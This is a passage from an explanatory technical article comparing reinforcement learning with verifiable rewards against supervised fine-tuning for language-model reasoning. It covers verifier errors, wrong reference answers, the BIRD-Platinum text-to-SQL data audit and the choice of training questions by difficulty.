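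VALOR also did not use final-answer rewards, and its training data had no reference answers. The reward combined six yes-or-no checks on the plan and the program, such as whether the code ran and whether the plan covered every spatial relationship in the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made four of these judgments, and the system's overall checks agreed with human labels in 87% of 100 sampled outputs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using the same scores and gives little evidence of how well training with only an answer key would have worked.

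### Results with final-answer rewards

ReFT provides the more direct test, because its reward depends on the final answer. The models were small even for early 2024, with about 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, using the same training questions for both methods, Luong and colleagues got these scores:

| Model and form of reasoning | SFT | ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, English | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Galactica, Python | 58.8% | 68.9% |
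| CodeLLAMA, English | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| CodeLLAMA, Python | 63.7% | 75.3% |

The extra accuracy took more computation. ReFT made 300 passes through the questions, generating new attempts each time, while SFT made 40 through its traces. More SFT would probably not have closed the gap, because by then the SFT models were already overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely to keep improving on new ones.

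The reward was slightly more generous than a strict outcome reward. On datasets with numerical answers, a wrong number earned 0.1 and a response with no usable answer earned 0. This partial reward gives the model something to learn from before it gets many answers right. Removing it lowered CodeLLAMA's Python score only from 75.3% to 74.4%, so it wasn't essential.

Unlike ReFT, which began with SFT on written traces, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between special markers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to proper use of the markers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts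 at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each question many times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its responses grew much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. The reward did not depend directly on length or checking, but attempts with those features were presumably right more often, so the updates made such attempts more common.

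R1-Zero shows that a strong model can learn to reason much better without SFT on reasoning traces, but not that it can do so without ever having seen written reasoning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had "been exposed to a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not include such text deliberately. In DeepSeek's account, this exposure lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then picks out and strengthens the good ones.

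R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek still used written reasoning to train the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, which began with a cold start on thousands of examples in a more conversational style, then went through further rounds of reward training and SFT. It scored 79.8% on the same AIME test, only slightly above R1-Zero, so the written examples and later stages added little to the score, at least on this test. Their main benefits were readability and broader skills such as following instructions.

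### Two theoretical accounts

Experiments on large models can't easily separate the effect of the reward from the effect of everything the model learned earlier. Theorists use much simpler models, where they can prove what each kind of training does. These proofs depend on assumptions, some of which matter a lot here.

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) study backtracking, which means returning from a dead end to try something else. They represent reasoning as a walk through a maze. A corridor leads to a fork with *W* branches, one of which has the target at its far end. Each branch is a row of *K* stages, and *L* parallel passages connect the two ends of each stage. A walker in the wrong branch has to get back to the fork. This is hard to do at random because, after the walker crosses a stage on the way back, one passage continues towards the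 fork and *L* passages lead back into the branch.

The SFT data consists of shortest paths to the target. No walker in these paths ever has to turn around, so SFT teaches the model to keep going forward and leaves its behaviour on the way back as random as before. RLVR makes the model walk into wrong branches and learn from what happens there. Wei and Kim prove that the expected number of steps to reach a target afterwards grows as follows:

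$$\text{after SFT:}\;\; W \cdot L^{K} \qquad\qquad \text{after RLVR:}\;\; W \cdot K$$

In their simulation of a maze with 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 passages, the model trained by RLVR needed about 900 steps. For that maze, *W* · *L*^*K* is roughly 460 billion.

The model in the proof is far simpler than a language model. It picks each move based only on the passage it is in and the direction it is facing, and ignores which target it should find. The proof also assumes that the model learned the maze's layout almost perfectly in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning uses only the sign of each gradient, not its size.

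The reward includes a penalty for every step. A walker who never stops will always find the target eventually, so every attempt in this setup earns the same reward for success. All of the learning therefore comes from the penalty, which lowers the total reward for long detours. Wei and Kim expect that a limit on the number of steps would work similarly, but they don't prove it.

The advantage also disappears with better SFT data. When Wei and Kim used SFT to train a fresh model on walks generated by the RLVR model, it learned to backtrack just as efficiently. Training on the shortest paths failed because they left out backtracking, as polished written solutions tend to do.

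*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for final-answer rewards. In one of its tasks, parity, the input is a string of *d* bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* particular bits. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but with only one layer. It has to discover which bits count, and it can work through the problem in steps, multiplying two values at a time.

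Reinforcement learning succeeds on this task if every step gets its own reward, and the model then learns the whole chain in a single update. These rewards require a checker that can determine the correct value of each step given the step before, which is far more than a reference answer. Ordinary SFT also teaches all the steps at once, since the model sees the correct earlier steps. If the model instead has to continue from its own earlier steps while being trained to match the fixed correct ones, it learns one step per update, because a later target is of little use until the earlier steps are right.

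These positive results depend on a simplified setup. The researchers let each step read only the values from the step before, so the model doesn't have to learn the structure of the chain. They also assume that the bits are random and that, as in Wei and Kim's proof, training follows the sign of an exact gradient.

Parity is hard to learn from a reward for the final answer alone. If the model has found all but one of the bits that count, its answers are still right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Many attempts earn a reward, but their reasoning is no better than that of the others, and getting closer to the right set of bits doesn't raise the pass rate until the model has the whole set. Lyu and colleagues make this precise by measuring how much the gradient varies with the target function. The variance is at most a constant divided by the number of candidate functions,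 which is 2^*d* for *d* bits. For 30 bits, the divisor is about a billion, so the useful part of the signal is tiny compared with the noise.

Most reasoning problems are easier to learn from final-answer rewards than parity is, because partly correct reasoning often improves the chance of a correct answer. The proof also draws the target at random from all 2^*d* possibilities, so nothing a model learned earlier could help it find the right one. In practice, pretraining does give a language model that kind of help.

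## Answers that can be checked, and the cost of wrong ones

The update in the previous section works only if the attempts that score 1 are the correct ones. A verifier can wrongly score a correct answer 0 (a false negative) or a wrong answer 1 (a false positive). How often each error occurs depends on the kind of check, and each kind of check needs something different from the dataset.

### What each kind of verifier needs

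Answer matching needs a question with a single correct answer, which a program must be able to find in the response and interpret. The answer to the Weng problem qualifies, but a model can write it in several ways. Suppose that one of the two right attempts in the group of eight ends in "10.00". A verifier that compares characters gives it 0. The developer might then loosen the rule to accept any final answer that contains "10". This rescues "10.00", but it also accepts the attempt that converts the minutes correctly and then writes 0.20 × 50 = 100. The advantages under each rule are:

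| Attempt | Sound check | Exact characters | Contains "10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, ends in 10 | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Right, ends in 10.00 | +1.73 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Wrong, ends in 100 | −0.58 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Five wrong attempts, ending in 600 | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

The strict rule makes a fully correct solution less likely, just as it would if the solution had ended in 600, while the loose rule makes a multiplication error more likely.

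*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that real answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers on average. Small settings matter a lot. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all equivalent to the reference. Checkers accept wrong answers less often, but one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

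Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these parsing problems because the answer is a single letter, but a model can guess it by luck. If a model guesses at random among four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one of eight attempts will be correct. With ten options, the chance is still 57%. If exactly one of the eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Lucky guesses should mostly average out, but they add noise. Whether a lucky guess counts as a verifier error depends on what the developer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

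For programming tasks, the usual verifier runs the model's program on unit tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs. The dataset needs enough tests to expose the ways a program could be wrong. Suppose the task is to write a function that calculates a babysitter's pay from an hourly wage and the number of minutes worked. A function that ignores the wage and divides the minutes by 5 gives the right answer for Weng, who earns 12 dollars an hour. It would pass any number of tests with that wage, but a single test with a different wage would catch the error.

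Unit tests tend to accept some incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Automatically generated tests can also reject correct programs. In one study of software repair, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

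Database queries need a different kind of check. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The dataset has to supply a working database and a reference query for each question. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) describes a verifier that runs the model's query and the reference query on the database and gives a 1 if the outputs match. This allows for different wordings of the same query, but different outputs can also properly answer the same question. In *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for a list of customers, which a query could properly answer with names, ID numbers or both. Most evaluation software stores only one reference query, and programs differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty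 results.

The most flexible verifier is a second language model that reads the response alongside the reference answer. It can match "ten dollars" to 10, and the reference can be a sentence instead of a number. But it accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit during training.

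### A rule-based scorer against a model judge

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared a rule-based scorer, a model judge and SFT on the same 50,000 training examples. The tasks were visual puzzles that a model solves by generating a video, such as one of a marker moving through a maze. Programs generated the puzzles, so every puzzle came with a complete solution. For each of 100 tasks, the team wrote a scorer that uses conventional image analysis to find the relevant objects and check their colours, positions, number or movement. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and crossing a wall in a maze lowers the score sharply.

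All three methods started from the same video model, which has 5 billion parameters. The model judge was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

| Further training on the 50,000 puzzles | All test tasks | Tasks seen in this training | Tasks never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.641 | 0.300 |
| SFT on solutions | 0.503 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Reward from model judge | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.345 |
| Reward from rule-based scorer | 0.548 | 0.719 | 0.377 |

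The two reward-trained models differed only in where the reward came from. Training on the judge's scores gained barely more than SFT did, so most of the advantage of reward training here depended on having an accurate score. The judges the team examined gave high marks to videos with obvious errors, such as a ball of the wrong colour, and low marks to some correct ones. When six judges scored the same videos twice with random sampling turned off, between 55% and 93% of each judge's scores changed.

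The rule-based scorer had an advantage in this comparison, because scorers of the same kind also graded the final test. A separate study with human raters gives some reassurance, since the scorers agreed with individual human preferences just over 60% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5. The highest possible agreement was 77%, because the raters disagreed among themselves. SFT was also at a disadvantage, since the starting model had already gone through SFT on a much larger set of similar puzzles and may have had less left to learn from it. A good scorer wasn't enough by itself, as the rule-based reward reached only 0.504 with a more conventional way of adding randomness to the attempts.

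### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfect verifier gives the wrong score if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose that whoever prepared the Weng record forgot to convert the minutes and stored 600 as the answer. The five attempts that multiply 12 by 50 would each get an advantage of +0.77, while the three that convert the minutes, including both correct solutions, would each get −1.29. The update would make the model less likely to convert the minutes, which is the step the problem is supposed to teach.

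The same slip does less damage in SFT if it affects only the final number. A trace that converts the minutes correctly and then ends in 600 has one or two bad tokens, and the model can still learn the conversion from the rest. In RLVR, the model learns only from the score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* that a mislabelled example reverses the learning signal.

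How much harm a wrong reference answer does depends on the mistake. If a typing error had turned the reference answer into 7,341, probably none of the eight attempts would match it, and the question would only waste computation. A wrong reference answer is more dangerous when the model often makes the same mistake, because training then rewards many wrong attempts.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

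In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reported a result that seemed to contradict all of this. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on standard mathematics tests even when trained with rewards such as random ones, credit for formatting alone and credit for wrong answers (summarised in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026). Training on wrong reference answers raised MATH-500 scores by up to 24 points, to within 5 points of the score from training on correct answers. Shao and colleagues suggested that training was bringing out reasoning patterns the model had learned in pretraining.

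Other researchers soon looked for less favourable explanations for the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced them for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not for a Llama model, and attributed them to test problems that Qwen had already seen in pretraining. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputed that its own training data overlapped with Qwen's, and put more weight on clipping, which can change how varied a model's attempts are even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later showed that training with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether the strings came with a request to solve a mathematics problem. It attributes this to random updates that happen to reinforce useful behaviour the prompt already produces.

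None of these accounts requires the model to learn anything from a wrong answer. They left open how much error in the rewards a developer can tolerate, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, addressed mathematically in January 2026. Their analysis comes down to a single number:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of right attempts that score 1. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong attempts that score 1. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and a coin flip has a *J* of 0. Under GRPO, the expected difference in advantage between a right attempt and a wrong one is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the sign of *J* decides which kind of attempt becomes more common:

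- If *J* is above 0, right attempts gradually take over. Errors slow this down but don't change where it ends. With a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.
- If *J* is 0, the model drifts without improving.
- If *J* is below 0, wrong attempts take over.

By this measure, the rule-based checker on MATH-500 has a *J* of about 0.90 and the model judge about 0.50. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting the rewards. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. But training eventually stops, so slower learning can mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards in this experiment. With a *J* of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

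The theory treats scoring errors as random, so every wrong attempt has the same chance of being marked correct. A wrong reference answer instead causes the same errors every time the question comes up, and it rewards one particular mistake. In the Weng example with 600 as the reference, neither right attempt scores 1, but five of the six wrong ones do. *J* for that question is 0 − 5/6, or about −0.83, even if the average over the dataset is well above zero.

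*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) re-examined the data behind the claim about wrong answers. Shao and colleagues had built that dataset from answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the reference answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

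To clean the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, ran a symbolic check against the longer list, and had GPT-5 look for matches the check had missed. They inspected samples by hand and revised the instructions until a sample of 100 contained no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose reference answers were almost certainly wrong.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on the cleaned set of wrong answers than after training on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME problems and 8.5 points on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than when it was rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Compared with its performance before training, it scored slightly higher with one attempt per question but up to 6.1 points lower with several. The damage from wrong answers grew steadily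 with their share, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

During training, the model earned average rewards 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with right ones. This is expected when the reference answers are the model's own mistakes, since it can easily produce them again. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

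Answers chosen at random were worse still, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A random answer rarely matches any of the model's attempts, but one possible reason for the harm is that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the few chance matches. In a group of 16 attempts, the size Zhu and Kang used, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87.

Zhu and Kang also trained five improved versions of GRPO on data in which half of the reference answers were wrong. Some discard groups in which every attempt gets the same score, some change the clipping, and one corrects the rewards for a known error rate and was given the true rate. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO trained on clean data.

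These results still show some models improving a little without correct answers, which fits the idea that training brings out existing habits, but they contradict the suggestion that correct answers hardly matter. An experiment by Lv and colleagues, included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, is harder to explain. It reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Reversing the rewards on a question favours all wrong answers equally, so no particular mistake gains much over the others. A wrong reference answer favours one specific mistake, and if similar mistakes recur across a dataset, the model can learn them as a habit.

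### A dataset in which half the answers were wrong

Text-to-SQL provides an example of the harm done by accidental errors. BIRD is a widely used collection of questions about realistic databases. Each record has a question, a database, a reference query and usually a note with background knowledge, such as the definition of a term in the question. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author with *Noisy Data is Destructive*, describes an audit of about 2,500 training records by SQL experts. They found mistakes in 52.1% of the reference queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the background notes, and 61.1% of the records had at least one error.

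One question is how many of the users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. The reference query instead looks for tweets with more than 10 likes, and it counts a man once for every such tweet because it omits DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates. Other queries return a single film when several tie for the most ratings, or calculate the range of basketball players' body mass index without excluding players whose height or weight is missing. Some questions have no answer in the database. Others have a correct but empty result, so a model can earn full marks with any query that returns nothing.

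In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026), Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google examined apparent failures by a text-to-SQL system on BIRD and two other collections. More than two-thirds of these failures came from flawed reference data.

Zhu and Kang measured the effect of such errors by training five models on 600 BIRD records, once as published and once after correcting the 372 that had mistakes. The models had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, and all of them scored lower with the original records, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The algorithm that corrects for a known error rate didn't reliably help here either.

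The larger corrected set, called BIRD-Platinum, led to a more striking result. Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained Kimi-K2.6, a strong Chinese model with downloadable weights, on either the published training set or BIRD-Platinum. They tested it on 498 BIRD questions with expert-corrected reference queries. One version of the test keeps the flaws in the original questions and notes, and the other corrects those too. With one answer per question, accuracy to the nearest whole number was:

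| Training of Kimi-K2.6 | Flawed questions kept | Questions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 85% |
| Published BIRD data, with corrected reward | 74% | 80% |
| BIRD-Platinum, ordinary reward | 89% | 90% |
| BIRD-Platinum, with corrected reward | 91% | 94% |

Training on the published data made the model perform worse than it did with no training, although that set has 3.8 times as many records. The model had learned the annotators' habits. In one test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in 5 of the 30 problems that required it.

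### Correcting the reward as well

The last row of the table includes two changes to the reward, which address problems that remain even when the reference queries are correct. The first problem is that a wrong query can return the right result on one particular database by coincidence, much as the function that divides minutes by 5 gives the right pay for anyone who earns 12 dollars an hour. In one case, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained only one item.

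To find out how common this was, Zhu, Choi and colleagues used VeriEQL, a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. Over 300 training steps, it found such a database for an average of 32.8% of the rewarded queries. The rate didn't fall as the model improved.

The other problem was that the model often ignored the background notes. One note defined "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model's query counted every recipe with less than 5. Of 33 failures that the team examined by hand, 8 were of this kind. The new prompt requires the model to turn each note into an explicit requirement and to check its query against each one before answering. The full reward is:

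$$R = \rho - 0.1 \times (\text{number of rules broken})$$

$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ} \\ 0.8 & \text{if the results match but VeriEQL finds a difference} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A query that VeriEQL rejects still earns 0.8 because VeriEQL is imperfect and can't handle some SQL features. The penalty for breaking rules depends on what the model writes before its final query, so it goes beyond an outcome reward. After the change, only 1 of 23 failures came from ignoring a note. Of the errors that remained after training on BIRD-Platinum, the two corrections together removed 25% on the version with flawed questions and 38% on the other version.

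In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues announced that the resulting model, ReViSQL-K2.6, had passed the human mark of 92.96%. It scored 93.0% on the version of the test with flawed questions when it wrote 16 queries for each question and chose one that gave the most common result, at a cost of $0.56 per question. They also reported that it was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, two leading general models of the time, at 12% to 15% of their cost.

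It is fairer to say the model performs about as well as people than to say it performs better. The gap between 93.0% and 92.96% is less than one question out of 498, and the human figure comes from a different set of BIRD questions. The model's lead over earlier systems is much more secure. The best open-source competitor, which adds several processing stages to GPT-5.2, scored 82.9%. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey that discusses an earlier version of ReViSQL, concludes that checking data carefully may now help more than building more elaborate systems.

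### What the experts' time went on

The experts who made BIRD-Platinum used a checklist to assess whether each question has only one reading, whether the database can answer it, and whether the reference query correctly handles ties, duplicates and missing values. They did not write explanations of how to solve the problems. They also chose the right way to compare answers for each question. For example, if a question asks for any two papers by an author, the verifier has to accept any valid pair, but if it asks for a ranked list, the rows have to be in order.

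A software reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 found only 24.5% of all errors, although 90.6% of the errors it flagged were real. An expert therefore examined each record before reading the software's report, and a second expert checked the result. The second expert rejected 16.2% of the first corrections, and some records took four rounds.

Checking a few thousand records still takes a lot of skilled work. Even though nobody has to write out the solutions, an expert often has to solve a problem to discover that its reference answer is wrong. This work gives the developer a correct answer to each problem and a sound way to check it, which leave the model free to find its own method.

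## Why the starting model must already solve some of the questions

Even with a correct answer key and a sound verifier, the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so if every attempt at the Weng problem ends in the wrong answer, 600, every advantage is 0. The same happens if every attempt ends in the correct answer, 10. In both cases, generating the group takes computation but doesn't change the model, apart from the effect of any drift penalty.

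SFT has no such requirement, since the model can learn from a written solution that it could never have found itself.

A group teaches something only if it contains both right and wrong attempts. For a question with pass rate *p* and a group of *G* attempts, the chance of that is:

$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

The middle term is the chance that all the attempts fail, and the last is the chance that they all succeed. In groups of 16, this works out as follows:

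| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

The model learns as little from questions it almost always gets right as from those it almost always gets wrong. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it makes an average of 1,000 attempts per success. That success gets a large advantage, but a single lucky attempt is weak evidence of which steps mattered.

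Some algorithms keep sampling answers to a question until one is correct. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) reports that this can triple the computation on average. The extra sampling can't help if the model's pass rate on the question is zero.

### Matching the questions to the model

Developers therefore often measure pass rates before training and discard the questions with the highest and lowest rates. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every candidate question 16 times and kept the questions it solved between 1 and 15 times. They sorted these into 15 bins by number of successes and drew from each bin in turn, so that every training set covered the whole range of difficulty.

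Each model therefore gets a different dataset. The smaller models solved none of the study's graph puzzles in 16 attempts, so the researchers used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for those puzzles. Even then, they had at most 882 training puzzles for the Qwen model and 256 for the Llama model. A dataset that suits one model may be useless to a weaker one and too easy for a stronger one.

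Sixteen attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. A question with a true pass rate of 5% produces no successes 44% of the time, so the filter discards many hard questions the model could have learned from. Pass rates also change during training. The model will soon solve every time a question that it now solves 15 times in 16, and it may start solving questions that the filter rejected as too hard, so measuring again partway through can help.

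A question can also pass the filter because the model guessed the answer. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, but those correct answers contain no reasoning worth reinforcing.

Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, an August 2026 comparison that controlled for difficulty, concluded that room for improvement alone is not enough for reinforcement learning to help after SFT. Its tasks involved structured output, not mathematics. The formula above gives one reason to expect this result, because a question with a pass rate of zero has the most room for improvement but provides no signal.

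### How far a few successes can go

Rahman and colleagues tested how much else can go wrong with the data once a model solves some of its questions. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, some of which had extra pretraining in mathematics, and Meta's Llama 3 models, which had general instruction tuning. The training questions came from mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and two kinds of computer-generated graph puzzle, and all the runs used GRPO. The researchers weakened the supervision in three ways: very few questions, wrong reference answers, and no reference answers.

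The first test used just eight questions, which the model attempted over and over. The researchers define saturation as the step at which the average training reward first came within 1% of its highest value. The gains below are in percentage points, from the start of training to saturation. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science questions.

| Eight training questions in | Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
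|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

The Qwen models improved a great deal, and at the saturation step they usually did about as well as they did with 2,048 questions. Llama's training reward rose much faster, but it improved less on new questions. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising the eight answers and needed at least 512 questions to learn much that carried over to new ones.

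The paper describes the Qwen models as having learned transferable reasoning patterns, but they may have learned less than that. In the table, eight science questions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics score as much as eight mathematics questions did, so the questions can hardly have taught it much mathematics. Training probably brought out habits the model already had, including simple ones like putting the answer in the required box. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, putting the answer in the box was enough to improve a related Qwen model's score.

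For the second test, the researchers replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models scored close to their results on clean data. The Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, while Llama, and Qwen on the graph puzzles, got worse once 50% were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically however many answers were wrong, which is consistent with memorisation.

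The third test replaced the answer key with other rewards. Majority voting treats the model's most frequent answer as correct, and self-certainty rewards the model for being confident. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematics training improved under majority voting. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while and then collapsed as it learned to give the same output every time, which guarantees that its answers agree. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

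**Why Llama memorised.** Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each trace supported the answer. In mathematics, a much smaller share of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's followed from the steps before them. Rewarding a correct answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning makes that answer more likely without reinforcing any reasoning that could help with another question. A lack of variety doesn't explain the memorisation, because Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's.

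This measure worked less well elsewhere. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers had supporting traces, and on the graph puzzles Llama's share was similar to Qwen's. To separate the models that generalised from those that didn't, the researchers had to combine the two measures and assess how varied the well-supported traces were. The judge was a language model, with only a small human check of its judgements.

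### The test with and without reasoning traces

Comparing Qwen with Llama can't show what causes the difference, because the two families differ in many ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore varied how they trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning. They first trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All copies then had SFT on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, half with long reasoning traces and verified answers, and the others with only the final solutions. Each copy then went through RLVR with eight questions, with 70% wrong answers, or with majority voting.

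| Training before RLVR | 8 questions | 70% wrong answers | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on final solutions | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| SFT on reasoning traces | Modest gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra mathematics text, then SFT on final solutions | Little or no gain | Modest gain | Little or no gain |
| Extra mathematics text, then SFT on reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

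Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model, included for comparison, stayed flat or got worse in all three settings.

A model trained on the final solutions to 43,500 problems can still be unable to learn from weak rewards, but training on the reasoning behind those solutions makes this learning possible. Extra mathematical text made the reasoning traces more effective but couldn't replace them. With traces, a larger share of the model's answers also followed from its reasoning, and training rewards took longer to level off.

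The result has three limits. The traces totaled about 1 billion tokens and the final solutions about 0.27 billion, so one group was trained on almost four times as much text. The researchers' word "necessary" applies only to weak supervision, since the instruction-tuned Llama did learn from 512 or more questions with correct answers. The result also comes from one small model in one subject.

### When the model solves almost nothing

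A cold start, which is a short round of SFT on reasoning traces like the one that begins ReFT, can raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. It doesn't have to teach the whole task. If it raises the pass rate on a question from 0.1% to 5%, the share of 16-answer groups that contain both right and wrong answers rises from 1.6% to 56%.

Even for a small cold start, someone has to write the traces. Yan and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a test with 2,500 questions from many disciplines, took the work of 1,000 people with graduate degrees, although its rationales are brief. During training, their method, FEST (May 2026), uses 128 worked examples picked at random from a set of 46,000 problems, and only the final answers for the rest.

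FEST applies GRPO to the answer-only problems. On the other 128, the model writes its own attempts, and a second loss makes the worked solution more likely relative to those attempts. The pull toward the worked solution weakens as the model comes to prefer it, which keeps the model from simply learning 128 texts by heart. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and averaged its accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems:

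| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the 128 problems | 39.8% |
| GRPO, including the 128 problems but not their solutions | 40.6% |
| GRPO plus SFT on the 128 solutions at a fading weight | 39.9% |
| FEST | 42.4% |

Three other small sets of worked examples gave between 41.2% and 41.6% with the same version of FEST, so the benefit is about 1.5 to 2.5 points. Simply adding the solutions through SFT had almost no effect. The experiment doesn't show that 128 examples can help a model that solves nothing, because GRPO was already working without them. With a higher learning rate, GRPO alone matched a rival method that used the full set of written traces.

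*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) puts solved examples in the prompt, before the training question, instead of training on them directly. At the start of training, half of the prompts include two examples. This share falls steadily to zero, so the model must eventually answer without examples. The reward depends only on the model's own response.

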